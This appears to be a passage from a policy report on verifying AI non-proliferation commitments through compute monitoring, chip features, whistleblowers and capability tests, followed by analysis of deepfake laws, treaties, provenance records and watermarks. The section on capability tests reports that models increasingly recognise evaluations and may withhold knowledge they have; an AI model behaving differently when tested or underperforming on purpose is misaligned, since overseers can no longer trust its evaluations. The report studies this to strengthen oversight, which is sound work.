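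Cloud companies also know how many chip-hours each customer buys, because they bill for them. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes a system in which developers would announce large training runs and cloud companies would check the announcements before supplying the chips. Such a system is technically feasible now. It would do less to restrain a developer that owns its data centres, because the developer would be reporting on itself.

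Limiting the connections between groups of chips would be more intrusive for the owner but would not expose more of its secrets. Scher and Thiergart give the example of groups of 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between groups. The chips could still answer users' questions but could not efficiently train a large model together. Inspectors would need access to the hardware, but not to any code. The main weakness of this method is that developers are learning to train models over slower connections.

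To stop large training runs today, governments would need cruder methods. In *Recent work on AI workload verification*, David (in Somerville) (2026) expects that they would have to shut down data centres and rely on inspectors and satellites until better tools were ready. The author is a self-described non-expert, but the conclusion fits the more technical assessments. Confirming that a data centre has no power is much easier than establishing what its chips are computing.

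### Security features built into the chips

Governments could have AI chips record their own work instead of monitoring the chips from outside. A feature called secure boot lets a chip start only with approved basic software. That software could log each job and sign a certificate stating which code and data produced a given model. Another feature, confidential computing, lets two parties run a program they have both approved without seeing each other's data. An evaluator could use it to test a model without obtaining the model's weights or showing the developer the test questions.

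This layer could give inspectors the fullest view of what chips do while exposing the fewest secrets. Parts of it already exist. Baker and colleagues describe a pilot in which the UK's AI Security Institute used confidential computing for safety tests with Anthropic and OpenMined, a privacy non-profit.

Verification through the chips themselves is difficult because the party under inspection owns them and can try to tamper with them. Intel reported that in 2024 researchers found 55 weaknesses in security features of this kind made by Intel and its rival AMD. Engineers often cannot repair a hardware flaw after manufacture, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each, for instance, would cost $120 billion. The inspectors would also have to trust the manufacturer, which would be hard for China with Nvidia's chips and for the United States with Huawei's.

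Counting operations on the chip raises the same problem. H100s already contain counters, but engineers designed them to find faults, not to resist a dishonest owner. One proposal that Ansari describes would add 10,000 small security blocks to each chip, taking up less than 1% of its area. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years before enough chips had such features. If work began in earnest now, enough chips would have them between 2032 and 2034. Ansari rates 20 hardware methods and finds that the ones a treaty would need most are the least mature.

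Experts disagree about whether this layer can ever work between states. Estimates reported by the UN Scientific Advisory Board range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility". Scher and Thiergart were fairly optimistic about adding a secure processor to existing chips, and thought the processor would take less than two years to design and test. But they assumed strong political support, and the grants that Baker and colleagues list for such devices in 2024 came to just $4.1 million.

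Engineers could go further and design chips that run only with regularly renewed permission. Whoever grants that permission could then control how the chips are used as well as verify it. After the US government's order to Anthropic in June 2026, few governments would want to depend on chips that a foreign authority could disable. Requiring several parties to approve any shutdown would reduce this risk but slow enforcement.

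### Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence

The remaining three layers rely on people. A large secret project would involve many people who could reveal it, including those who build the data centres. Meta listed 529 contributors to Llama 3, and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 for its first Gemini models.

Under a whistleblower programme, inspectors would show employees some of their employer's declarations and give them a safe way to report anything false. Scher suggests large rewards, like those of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. For an international agreement, Scher also suggests asylum for whistleblowers and their families. The Paris Call already promises confidential channels, but these would do little to protect an employee who reports to the national government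 if that government ordered the violation.

Interviews could catch people who intend to lie, since colleagues may struggle to keep their false stories consistent. Inspectors and the host government would agree on the questions beforehand to protect trade secrets. Polygraphs would add little, because scientists have not established that they are reliable for screening.

National intelligence agencies can look for violations without anyone's permission. They can intercept messages, recruit informants and trace payments for chips. They may also collect far more information than they need to check an agreement, so this method does not protect the inspected party's secrets. Most countries would have to trust what the larger powers told them. Baker and colleagues think the suspicion between the United States and China could partly reassure other countries.

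Governments can use all three of these methods today, which makes them the most practical layers of verification for the next few years. Their effectiveness is uncertain, though, because a violator could let very few people know about the violation. AI is making that easier by taking over work that once needed many engineers.

### What hardware checks miss

All the methods that count chips or monitor how owners use them can miss dangerous abilities that spread without a large training run.

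*Copied weights.* Stealing a copy of a model moves no chips, so a chip register would not reveal the theft. Auditors can check a developer's security, but they cannot prove that no copy has been taken. Scher and Thiergart suggest keeping the weights inside a closely monitored data centre with strong security, which would help only until the first theft.

*Distilled models.* A developer that trains on a stronger model's answers benefits from compute that somebody else used, so its own run may stay below the threshold. Ansari finds that the European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States have no independent technical way to check whether developers have used such methods to avoid compute thresholds. The company that provides the stronger model can look for suspicious patterns of use. Outside evaluators could also look for models that perform much better than their declared training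 would explain. Such a result would justify an investigation but would not prove a violation, because nobody can predict very precisely how well a model will perform from the amount of training.

*Published methods.* A government can easily see that a researcher has published a better training method, but it cannot find out who has read it. Inspectors might detect the method if someone used it on a large cluster. Scher proposes that they check the code for large training runs for techniques that were unknown when the agreement began. A secret project could still develop new methods on a small cluster but would risk discovery if it used them on a monitored one.

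Scher lists 28 ways to enforce limits on AI research. For secret projects, the most promising are whistleblowers and intelligence. For known laboratories, Scher prefers automatic checks of their code and of the tasks they give to AI models. Auditors could also be stationed at the laboratories, as the United States has stationed inspectors at every nuclear power plant since 1978.

Such checks would expose nearly everything a laboratory does, unless automated tools could report violations without revealing the rest. Scher acknowledges that governments could also misuse the checks to suppress legitimate research or political opponents. Making the research illegal, which a declaration could not do, would deter many people by itself, and Scher guesses that the total effort would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. Verification will also become harder once AI systems can do most of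 the research, because a secret project would then need chips but hardly any experts who might reveal it.

### The limits of capability tests

If governments cannot reliably control how an ability spreads, they could try to test each model for it. Seeing a model do the task is strong evidence that it has the ability. Failure is much weaker evidence that it lacks the ability, because someone else might get a better result with clearer instructions, extra software or a little more training. According to Scher, it is not currently feasible to set an upper bound on what a model can do.

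This weakens Righetti's argument that a model that fails a test for a dangerous skill is probably safe. The argument holds only if the testers have tried hard to bring out the skill, including by retraining the model. Even then, the result is valid only for a limited time, because users may discover new ways to get more capability from the same weights.

Models also increasingly recognise when they are being tested. Scher cites Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview and a report by Meta's safety teams, both from 2026, and concludes that current evaluation methods are not robust to such models. A model that recognises a test may not behave as it would with an ordinary user. If it performs badly on a question about pathogens, the testers may not know whether it lacks the knowledge or is withholding it. They can retrain it to be more forthcoming, but they cannot be sure that this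 has worked.

Testers must also have the right model, since a company could submit a weaker version for testing and then use a stronger one. Scher and Thiergart suggest using confidential computing to show that the tested and deployed models have the same weights, although current chips may not be secure enough to convince a rival state. Open-weight models avoid this problem because anyone can test the published weights.

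### Which promises governments could check

The clauses that a non-proliferation declaration might contain differ greatly in how well other governments could check them:

| Promise | Can others check it? | How, and what is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Publish weights only after a posted test | Now | Publication is visible, but the amount of training is partly the developer's word |
| Provide money or computing time, and give notice before ending access | Now | The recipients know what they got |
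| Report national chip totals | Roughly now | Sales records give an estimate; precision needs a register |
| Give notice of large training runs | Later | Needs reliable taps, sensors or chip features |
| Test private models before use | Later | Needs secure testing and proof that the company uses the model it submitted |
| Guard weights | In part | Auditors can check the defences, but cannot rule out a theft |
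| Report stolen weights and other incidents | Not reliably | A concealed incident comes to light only through leaks, intelligence or its effects |
| Give no restricted weights to armed groups | Not reliably | Depends on intelligence |
| Hold back from risky research | Not reliably | Small projects are too easy to hide |

The sample clause on publishing weights applies to models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, but outsiders can work out that figure only if they know how much text the developer used. Consider a published model with 100 billion weights, all of which it uses for every token. By the usual rule of six operations per weight and token, training on 15 trillion tokens would take 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just below the threshold. Training on 20 trillion would take 1.2 × 10²⁵, and the model would need a test. Anyone can count the weights in the published file, but the file doesn't record the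 number of training tokens. Drafters should close this gap, for example by also requiring a test for any model above a certain number of weights.

Checking the promises that governments cannot yet verify will depend largely on funding to develop the tools. Baker and colleagues recommend building prototypes, testing them in pilot projects and having leading security experts attack them before mass production. Governments could start the pilots under a declaration, without waiting for a treaty. The United States and China could each volunteer one data centre that does no secret work and let the other side's engineers test power meters there. Each country would reveal very little, and both would learn how large the measurement errors are, which determines the lowest threshold they could enforce.

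## What counts as a deepfake, and what a declaration could forbid or require

Most deepfakes come to light because their makers want somebody to see them, whereas a secret data centre may stay hidden for years. Deciding which deepfakes governments should act against is difficult, because the same software can dub a film, mock a minister or put a schoolgirl's face on a naked body. A declaration therefore needs to define deepfakes and, separately, set rules for what people may do with them.

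### Three legal definitions

The European Union's AI Act has one of the broadest definitions. Under Article 3(60), a "deep fake" is an image, sound recording or video that AI has generated or manipulated, that resembles "existing persons, objects, places, entities or events", and that would "falsely appear to a person to be authentic or truthful". *Discussion Paper on Deepfakes and Criminal Law* (Peralta Gutiérrez, 2026), a draft for a Council of Europe working group, gives the Act's definition with "any other content" added to the list of formats, which would include written text. A declaration should exclude text, as the Act itself does, because forged letters and invented quotations are old problems with their own laws.

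The US Take It Down Act, a 2025 federal law, defines a "digital forgery" far more narrowly, as an intimate picture or video of an identifiable person, made or altered with software, that a reasonable person could not tell from a genuine one.

A 2024 amendment to Australia's criminal code makes it an offence to send sexual material showing an adult without that adult's consent, whether the material is a genuine recording or made with software. The offence does not depend on how realistic the material is. *When It's Not You, But Your Face*, an essay by Sharma, an Indian law student, calls this approach "source-agnostic".

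| Case | EU AI Act | US Take It Down Act | Australian offence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satirical video of a politician | Only if it could pass for real | Not unless sexual | Not unless sexual |
| Film dubbed in an actor's cloned voice | Probably | No | No |
| Lightly edited holiday photograph | Usually not | No | No |
| Digital double that an actor has licensed | Yes | No | No |
| Sexual image made and shared without consent | If realistic | If realistic | Yes |
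| Cloned voice in a fraud | Yes | No | No |
| State's forged video of a foreign leader | Yes | No | No |

Obvious satire falls outside the EU definition of a deepfake because nobody would take it for real. If the satire is realistic, the definition covers it, but its maker only has to give viewers a notice that does not spoil the work. A parody that fools nobody on a comedian's own channel can become a deepfake, without being altered, if a stranger reposts it without the caption and viewers take it for real.

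Studios can now dub a film by cloning an actor's voice in another language and adjusting the lips to match. The EU definition of a deepfake, read literally, covers this, since the actor appears to speak a language he may not know. A line in the credits should be enough disclosure.

*Edited photographs.* Brightening a photograph of a protest with an AI tool does not make the scene false, but erasing a police officer from it does, even though the erasure may change fewer pixels. A good definition would therefore depend on whether the edit changes what the picture appears to prove.

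An advertiser that uses an actor's digital double with the actor's consent has still made a deepfake under EU law and has to disclose it. This is reasonable because the actor's consent does not stop customers from being misled. Peralta Gutiérrez describes Spanish draft legislation under which permission to use a person's image in one context would not automatically extend to AI versions in another.

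A definition based on deception works badly for sexual images. Labelling a fake nude "made with AI" removes the false appearance, and arguably means the image is no longer a deepfake, but it does almost nothing to help the woman shown. The American wording may leave a similar gap. The Australian wording closes it because the offence depends on consent.

In 2024 the British engineering company Arup reported losing more than $25 million to fraud after an employee joined a video conference in which AI imitated the senior executives. The imitations fit the EU definition of a deepfake, but the crime was the theft, and a skilled mimic could have done the same harm by telephone without AI.

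During the war in Ukraine, a fabricated video appeared to show President Volodymyr Zelensky telling his soldiers to surrender. The video clearly meets the EU definition of a deepfake, but a duty to label deepfakes is useless against a government that wants to deceive people.

The EU definition also misses AI-generated images of child abuse if the software has invented the child, because the image then resembles no existing person. Danish police identified a seller who distributed AI-generated child abuse images by subscription, and found tens of thousands of them.

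A declaration could reasonably borrow the EU definition for a clause on labelling. A clause on crimes would do better to describe the act, such as sharing a sexual image without consent or taking money by deception. A prosecutor would then have to prove the harm and the intent, but not that the file was a deepfake.

### Where national laws agree and differ

*Deepfake Laws Fracture as AI Giants Pledge Self-Regulation* (Mills, 2026) reports that the EU's labelling duties began to apply on 2 August 2026. They cover businesses and other professional users, and breaches lead to fines, not prison. Peralta Gutiérrez notes that the EU's AI Act does not cover people who use AI for purely personal purposes, so national criminal law has to deal with cases such as a teenager faking a nude picture of a classmate. A 2024 EU directive gives member states until June 2027 to make sharing such images a crime.

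In February 2026, the European Parliament's legal affairs committee received a proposal to prohibit AI systems for making sexual images of people without consent. A ban on "nudification" apps, which turn ordinary photographs into fake nudes, began to apply on 2 December (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). It also covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material. Because the ban restricts the tool as well as its misuse, it is in effect a small non-proliferation rule. It could have helped in the Spanish town of Almendralejo, where minors used an app on the messaging service Telegram to "undress" girls' social media photographs. But it cannot control image models that people have already downloaded and run at home.

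Since September 2025, China has also required AI services to put visible or audible labels on many kinds of synthetic content and add hidden data to the files, and platforms to check for that data. These rules cover synthetic text and pictures that imitate nobody, so they are much broader than a rule on deepfakes. Their purpose also differs from the EU's, since Peralta Gutiérrez lists maintaining public order among the aims of China's rules on synthetic content.

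India amended its internet rules in February 2026 to require labels on realistic synthetic audio and video, with an exemption for routine edits such as colour correction. Platforms must remove unlawful material within three hours of an official order. Sharma argues that India's older criminal offences are based on the assumption that a real recording exists, which would leave many victims of wholly synthetic images without a remedy.

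The United States has no general federal labelling law. The Take It Down Act makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of a person without consent, including computer-made ones, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. Rules on deepfakes in elections come from the states. By Mills' count, more than 30 had passed laws on AI deepfakes in political advertising by June 2026. Most of these laws require disclaimers, some prohibit deceptive synthetic media, and a few give candidates something like a property right in their own likeness.

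Mills reports that federal judges have struck down several of these laws, in California, Hawaii and, in September 2026, Montana, for violating the constitutional protection of free speech, although the Montana ruling was narrow. Mills attributes the California and Hawaii rulings to the lack of an exemption for satire, but California's law allowed satire that carried a label. The California case began with a parody of a Kamala Harris campaign video, and the judge observed that a label of the required size would have filled the screen.

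Legislators elsewhere have gone further. In 2024, Latvia made it a crime to use deepfakes to influence elections. South Korea punishes people for possessing sexual deepfakes as well as for making and spreading them. Peru treats the use of AI as an aggravating factor in certain crimes.

National laws are thus fairly similar on sexual images and child abuse, and many governments accept some form of labelling. The laws differ most on political content. They also differ on who bears the duties. The EU places them on the person who uses the AI system, China on the service and the platform, and the United States mainly on the publisher of an intimate image and the site that hosts it.

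### International texts on deepfakes

Most of what governments have agreed internationally on deepfakes concerns sexual ones, especially of children. At Evian on 17 June 2026, the leaders of the G7 and partners including India, Brazil, Egypt, Kenya and South Korea issued a statement on protecting minors online. *G7 and Global Partners Launch Roadmap to Secure Digital Space for Minors* (2026), a report by the Indian news agency ANI, lists child sexual abuse material, intimate images shared without consent, and deepfakes among the content the leaders want prohibited. The leaders called the prohibition "a non-negotiable principle" and said that digital services "must implement effective detection and removal measures".

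A literal ban on all deepfakes would cover dubbed films and licensed advertisements. Given the subject of the statement, the leaders presumably meant sexual and abusive deepfakes, but a declaration should say so explicitly. The statement is still evidence of what is possible, since the United States belongs to the G7 and several of the partners belong to the G20. The leaders asked officials to assess progress by the end of 2026.

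Sixty-one data protection authorities have issued a joint declaration on AI images and videos that depict real people without their knowledge or consent. Digital Watch's *Global privacy regulators warn of rising AI deepfake harms* reports that they singled out intimate deepfakes of children and vulnerable people and called for coordinated action. As regulators, they cannot commit their governments to creating new criminal offences, but they can immediately apply existing privacy law to companies, which heads of government cannot do by signing a statement.

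France, Spain and Kenya lead a coalition on children's rights and AI, which they launched in Geneva in July 2026 during the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Japan, Canada, Brazil, Italy and South Korea have joined, along with UN agencies such as UNICEF. According to *"딥페이크서 아이들 지키자"⋯유엔서 '아동용 AI 출시 전 점검' 논의* (정, 2026), the coalition published an action plan in September that includes joint work against deepfakes and AI-made child abuse material. Its most demanding idea is that AI services marketed as good for children should eventually need approval before release. That would do more to make chatbots safe than to prevent deepfakes, because nudification apps aren't marketed as good for children.

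The Council of Europe has done the most detailed drafting. Its working group on AI and criminal law chose to focus on deepfakes after concluding that AI and crime in general was too broad a subject. In January 2026 it sent a questionnaire to its 19 national delegations, and 16 replied. Twelve supported an international instrument on deepfakes, while Germany and the United Kingdom opposed one. Eleven favoured a non-binding recommendation, four a protocol to an existing treaty and three a new convention, with delegations allowed to choose more than one. The Council of Europe reported that by June the group was preparing a recommendation.

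### The Vienna talks and the UN cybercrime convention

Russian media reported on 4 December 2026 that a Russian official had asked for international rules making malicious deepfakes a crime. Pyotr Ilyichev, a department director at the foreign ministry, told the UN's crime prevention commission that talks planned for Vienna in January 2027 should focus on criminal liability for the malicious use of AI, including creating deepfakes (Рахубовская, *Россия призвала ООН наказывать за дипфейки*, 2026).

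Those talks are about a supplementary protocol to the UN Convention against Cybercrime, also called the Hanoi Convention. When the General Assembly adopted the convention in December 2024, it asked the committee that had drafted it to negotiate a protocol on additional offences. The protocol would be a treaty, which Modi's proposed compact might not be, but it is far from being in force. The convention itself needs 40 ratifications to take effect and has three, from Azerbaijan, Qatar and Vietnam, according to the Russian legal news agency RAPSI.

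Several articles of the convention already apply to deepfakes without using the word. The text published by the Council of the European Union includes these:

- Article 12 covers forged electronic data that somebody intends others to treat as authentic "for legal purposes", such as a fabricated video offered as evidence in court.
- Article 13 covers causing a loss of property by deception through a computer system. A cloned voice that persuades a clerk to transfer money fits well.
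- Article 14 covers child sexual abuse material, including visual material that "represents" a person under 18. But a state may limit the offence, for example to material showing an existing person, so invented children may be left out in some countries.
- Article 16 covers sharing an intimate image of an adult without consent.

The last of these has a serious gap because it defines an intimate image as a "visual recording" that was "private at the time of the recording". Sharma points out that a synthetic nude was never a private recording of anyone. A drafter could answer that the article covers recordings "made by any means", but the privacy condition still makes little sense for an event that never happened. The convention allows states to pass stricter laws to protect victims but does not oblige them to.

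Governments disagree about whether the protocol should fill such gaps or do much more. *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?* (Anjum and Abdalla, 2026) describes their submissions. Russia's draft covers extremism, public disorder and "historical content" as well as criminal uses of AI, with a catch-all for other harmful acts committed through computer systems. China wants to criminalise the intentional spread of false information using AI. It also proposes possible liability for companies that provide advertising, technical support or payment services when they should have known that criminals were using those services.

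The United States, which has not signed the convention, calls the protocol premature because nobody has tested the convention yet (Digital Watch's *UN Cybercrime Convention Protocol talks reveal competing visions*). Brazil, Nigeria and Ecuador want to proceed within limits. Brazil has raised technology-facilitated violence against women and children, but warns against offences that lack enough international agreement. The EU, Norway and New Zealand are wary of adding offences merely because a technology is new.

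The United Kingdom has suggested a sensible test, which asks whether the convention is insufficient and whether other international agreements also leave a gap. Sexual deepfakes of adults would probably pass this test, but fraud would not, because Article 13 of the convention already covers it. The general crime of making malicious deepfakes that Ilyichev proposes would cover both, along with a good deal of political speech.

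### Possible clauses, from most to least likely

The Council of Europe questionnaire is the best available guide to which clauses governments would accept, but it covers only 16 European states. The ranking below is a judgement based on the questionnaire, national laws and the texts already described.

| Rank | Clause | Signs of support | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Crimes involving child abuse material and sexual images without consent | 12 of 16 European states for each; the G7 statement; many national laws | Overlap with existing treaties |
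| 2 | Voluntary labelling | The General Assembly's 2024 resolution; laws in the EU, China and India | Mandatory labels would divide states |
| 3 | Help for victims | A Council of Europe recommendation; Ukraine's proposal on compensation | Money |
| 4 | Police cooperation | 7 of 16; two existing treaties | Fear of surveillance |
| 5 | Removal of sexual images on request | American law; the G7 statement | Deadlines and wrongful removal |
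| 6 | No state deepfakes of foreign officials | Complaints from Russia and Ukraine | Proving who made them |
| 7 | A crime of misleading the public with deepfakes | 8 of 16; Chinese and Russian proposals | Free expression |

**Sexual deepfakes and child abuse material** are also the deepfake crimes that European police and courts see most. Half of the states that answered an earlier Council of Europe survey had cases or investigations involving AI-assisted crime, and 77% of the offences they reported were of these two kinds. The survey did not capture unreported crimes, so fraud may be more common than this figure suggests.

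Drafters would have to decide whether an offence should require intent to cause harm. The Council of Europe asked its members about people who act "with intent to cause harm or obtain a benefit", wording that might excuse someone who made a synthetic sexual image as a joke. In January 2025, Britain considered a broader offence that would have covered making such an image even if nobody shared it, and would have counted sexual gratification as a motive. For an international text, the easiest common minimum is probably to criminalise sharing such images without consent.

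> **Illustration 3, a clause on sexual deepfakes.** By 31 December 2028, each of our governments will propose a law making it a crime to share a sexual image of an identifiable adult without that person's consent, whether a camera or a computer produced the image and whether or not it carries a label. The law will separately prohibit sexual images of children, including images of children who do not exist.

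Governments could check this promise by reading one another's bills, but they would learn less about how often prosecutors used the new laws. The clause should also allow responses other than prison, because the people who make these images are sometimes children themselves, as in Almendralejo.

A declaration could easily repeat the General Assembly's 2024 wording on labelling, but that would change little. A stronger clause would commit governments to require labels on realistic depictions of real people and events, with a lighter duty for art and satire. The EU and India could probably accept such a clause with few changes to their laws. The United States might not, given its resistance to new rules on AI companies and its courts' treatment of compulsory labels on political satire.

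Almost nobody will argue against helping victims, which makes it tempting to promise help without a budget. In March 2026 the Council of Europe adopted a recommendation on violence against women and girls that technology makes easier. It encourages governments to improve victims' access to justice and to use civil and administrative law as well as prosecution (CADE Project's *Council of Europe adopts recommendations on AI equality and technology-facilitated violence*). Spain's draft legislation would presume harm, so a victim would not have to prove in a civil case that a fake image had damaged her. A declaration could also promise free legal help and a single public office that contacts all the platforms on a victim's behalf.

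**Police cooperation.** The maker of a deepfake, the victim and the company that hosts it may be in three different countries. Police then need the account records preserved before the company deletes them. Governments could name a contact office for such cases and promise to answer urgent requests within a fixed time. The Council of Europe's 2001 Convention on Cybercrime already provides much of the legal basis. Russia never signed it, but Meduza's *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against ‘extremism’* (2026) reports that 82 countries have joined, including the United States, Brazil and Nigeria.

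Only seven of the 16 European states wanted a deepfake instrument to cover international cooperation, perhaps because they already have that treaty. In comments on a 2023 draft of the UN convention, the human rights groups Article 19 and Human Rights Watch (2023) objected to wider police powers without adequate safeguards. A declaration could partly address this concern by limiting cooperation to acts that are crimes in both cooperating countries, starting with sexual images and fraud.

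**Removal.** The American deadline of 48 hours gives platforms time to review a complaint, but a fake nude can reach an entire school in an afternoon. A shorter deadline would help victims but make mistakes more likely. The removal requirement should therefore cover only sexual images, at least at first. If it covered any alleged deepfake, a politician could have a genuine but embarrassing recording taken down by calling it fake. People whose posts are removed also need a way to appeal.

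**A promise about officials.** No government appears to have proposed exactly this promise, but Russia and Ukraine, which are at war, both have reasons to want it. In November 2026, Ernest Chernukhin of the Russian foreign ministry complained about deepfakes of the foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, and said that no international rules dealt with them (Степунин, *МИД РФ: Дипфейки необходимо регулировать нормами международного права*, 2026). Ukraine, whose president appeared in the false surrender video, told the Council of Europe that a text should address deepfakes made as state policy or as part of hybrid warfare.

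Governments could simply promise not to make, commission or knowingly spread synthetic media that falsely shows another state's officials speaking or acting. Unlike Ilyichev's request, this would restrict only governments and leave citizens free to mock foreign ministers. Violations would be hard to prove, because an intelligence service can hire a contractor who publishes through anonymous accounts, and the government can deny everything. The promise also would not cover a forged video of unnamed soldiers committing a massacre, which might do more damage than one of a minister.

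A declaration could usefully include a contact point where one government could ask another, within minutes, whether a leader's recorded statement was genuine. This would work even if a private group had made the forgery.

**Misleading the public.** Eight of the 16 European states wanted to address deepfakes that seriously affect democracy, public order or security, three did not, and the others were undecided or wanted a narrower question. Support for addressing these deepfakes doesn't imply support for criminalising them. When Council of Europe members discussed a separate text on foreign information manipulation in June 2026, Germany insisted on excluding any criminalisation (Council of Europe's *List of Decisions*, 2026). American courts have been striking down state laws on the subject, so the United States could hardly promise a broad offence of this kind even if its government wanted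 one.

### The free-expression objection

A law against malicious deepfakes gives officials a reason to punish people who embarrass them. CADE Project's *UN cybercrime protocol talks expose disagreements* explains this risk by distinguishing attacks on computers from offences that concern what people publish. Most governments can recognise a stolen password, but they disagree widely about what counts as extremism or unlawful speech. An international text that used such terms could therefore oblige one country to help another pursue its critics.

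Given the history of the UN cybercrime convention, a crime of malicious deepfakes that doesn't define malice would invite abuse. Meduza reports that Russia wanted the convention to cover extremism, subversion and "discrediting the authorities", but that it mostly covers offences such as hacking and fraud. Propp (2026), in *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse*, calls the January meeting another opening for Russia's "information control agenda".

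The best reply is to choose offences that do not require a court to rule on political truth. To convict someone of sharing a fake nude, a judge has to decide whether the image is sexual, whether it shows an identifiable person and whether that person consented. In a fraud case, the judge has to decide whether somebody lost money through deliberate deception. China's proposed offence of spreading false information would instead require officials to decide which account of an event was correct.

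Sexual deepfakes also suppress speech. Sharma cites the fake pornographic video of the Indian journalist Rana Ayyub as an example of how such images publicly shame people into silence. A narrow law against them helps women in journalism and politics keep speaking, so free expression is a reason to include that clause, even though it is also a reason to oppose the broader ones.

Other replies are weaker. Article 6 of the UN convention provides that nothing in it permits the suppression of human rights, including freedom of expression. But each government would interpret that article for itself, and the governments most likely to abuse the convention would probably interpret the article narrowly. *Information Integrity and AI Regulation* (Colomina, Gonzalez and García, 2025), a brief for the G20, recommends relying on human rights standards such as the UN's Rabat Plan of Action. The Rabat test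 directs courts to consider the speaker's intent, the reach of the speech and the likelihood of harm. Those factors are useful for judging deepfakes too, but the test was designed for incitement to hatred, not for falsehood.

Labels interfere with speech less than bans do, but an oversized warning can still ruin a joke, and hidden data that named the maker could expose a dissident. A labelling clause should therefore require disclosure that the content is synthetic without requiring the maker's name.

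Peralta Gutiérrez suggests expressly excluding legitimate artistic, satirical, journalistic and research uses from a Council of Europe text. This would protect a reporter who shows part of a forged speech to debunk it. Without the word "legitimate", anyone could post a fake nude of a politician and call it satire. For sexual images, drafters should replace the general exclusion with a short list of permitted acts, such as giving a copy to the police or a court.

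## How deepfakes can be labelled, detected and traced to their makers

A promise to label synthetic media is useful only if the labels survive copying and somebody can read them. An AI company can attach a signed provenance record to each file or hide a watermark in the picture or sound. For files with neither, investigators have to use detectors, programs trained to recognise fakes. Tests from 2025 and 2026 found serious weaknesses in all three methods, and none of the methods can establish whether a government was behind a deepfake.

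### Provenance records

The main standard for provenance records comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose members include Google, Meta, OpenAI, Sony and the Associated Press. Under C2PA's *Content Credentials*, the text of the standard, a camera, editing program or AI service makes a record in roughly four steps:

1. It writes down facts about the file, such as the tool used, the time, any edits and whether AI played a part.
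2. It computes a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, and adds this to the record.
3. It signs the record with a secret key. A certificate links the key to a company or device.
4. It stores the signed record, which C2PA calls a manifest, with the file.

Software can later check the signature and recompute the hash. If both match, the viewer knows who signed the record and that the picture has not changed since. *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft study (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), stresses that this does not prove the content is true, because the viewer still has to trust the signer. Someone could point a signing camera at a screen showing a deepfake, and the record would correctly state that a camera took the picture.

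Even the guarantee that a picture is unchanged has limits. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026) notes that some parts of a file can lie outside the check, so anyone can alter them without breaking the signature. It also says that C2PA's supporters have sometimes oversold the standard. Young and colleagues add that an ordinary offline camera cannot produce a high-confidence record unless its maker builds in secure hardware.

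The biggest practical problem is that records get lost. Screenshots, re-encoding and most uploads remove them, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). The viewer then loses the signer's name, the date and the history of edits, while the picture looks the same. A missing record proves very little, since most genuine files never had one. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) argues that to deter people from stripping records, platforms would have to treat missing records as suspicious, which would require genuine content to carry them too. Until nearly every camera made records, this policy would also cast suspicion on genuine footage, such as a protester's video of the police shot on an old phone.

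Platforms also often fail to show labels on AI content. In October 2025 Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, reported on 516 posts of AI images and videos that it had put on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled only 169 of them, or 33%. In March 2026 Indicator repeated the audit with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools:

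| Platform | Share labelled, March 2026 |
|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% |
| Pinterest | 67% |
| YouTube | About 50% |
| TikTok | About a third |
| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105 images) |

All the platforms except Instagram had improved since October. Some of the failures began with the AI companies. Meta, for example, did not seem to be adding C2PA records to images from its own AI website, although it sits on C2PA's steering committee. But IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news industry, notes that LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labelled everything made with OpenAI's tools. This suggests that platforms can label AI-generated content when they receive the signals, and that much of the problem is a lack of effort and coordination.

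An earlier test by The Washington Post had a worse result. According to *Platform Transparency Falters* (2025), the Post's reporters uploaded one AI-generated video to eight platforms, and only YouTube told viewers it was synthetic, in a notice that was hard to find. One video is a very small sample, but the finding is consistent with Indicator's first audit.

### Watermarks

A watermark is harder to lose because it is part of the picture. In Google's system, SynthID, one neural network (the encoder) adds a pattern to the finished image that people cannot see, and another (the decoder) checks for it. The pattern can also encode a short message, such as which model made the image. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) reported that Google had marked over ten billion images and video frames this way.

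Engineers have to balance durability, image quality and message length. A stronger mark survives more editing but may spoil the picture, and a longer message is harder to recover from a damaged copy. Engineers must also decide how strong the evidence must be before the decoder reports a mark. Gowal and colleagues compared systems at a setting where the decoder wrongly reports a mark in only 0.1% of unmarked images. At this setting, a system misses more marks than it would at a looser one.

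In July 2026, Reuters tested how well a rival system survives ordinary editing, using 40 images made with Meta's new image generator, which hides a watermark called Content Seal in each one. Meta's detection tool recognised all 40 originals but missed 55% of them after reporters cropped them to between a third and a half of their original size (Vyas and Davis, *Meta AI image detector fails to identify some of its own cropped*, 2026). With so few images, the true failure rate for crops like these could be from about 40% to 70%. Meta replied, fairly, that the tool was a preview and that heavy cropping can destroy the signal, but people often crop pictures without meaning to hide anything.

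SynthID has similar limits. EBU Spotlight (2026), the verification service of Europe's public broadcasters, saw it fail on a photograph of a screen showing a Google AI image. Internet users have also published tools that they claim remove the watermark.

Watermarks cover only the output of companies that choose to add them. SynthID adds its watermark after the model has made the image, and someone running an open-weight model at home can skip a step like that. A developer could instead train the model to produce marked images, but a user with the weights could try to retrain it not to. Investigators can therefore infer almost nothing from the absence of a watermark if the forger may be skilled.

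Large companies are cooperating more. *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice* (Massin, 2026) lists Apple, ElevenLabs, Kakao, Nvidia and OpenAI as partners in using SynthID. Meta and TikTok have their own systems. Each company's detector generally recognises only content from its own tools, so a journalist checking a suspicious picture may have to try several websites.

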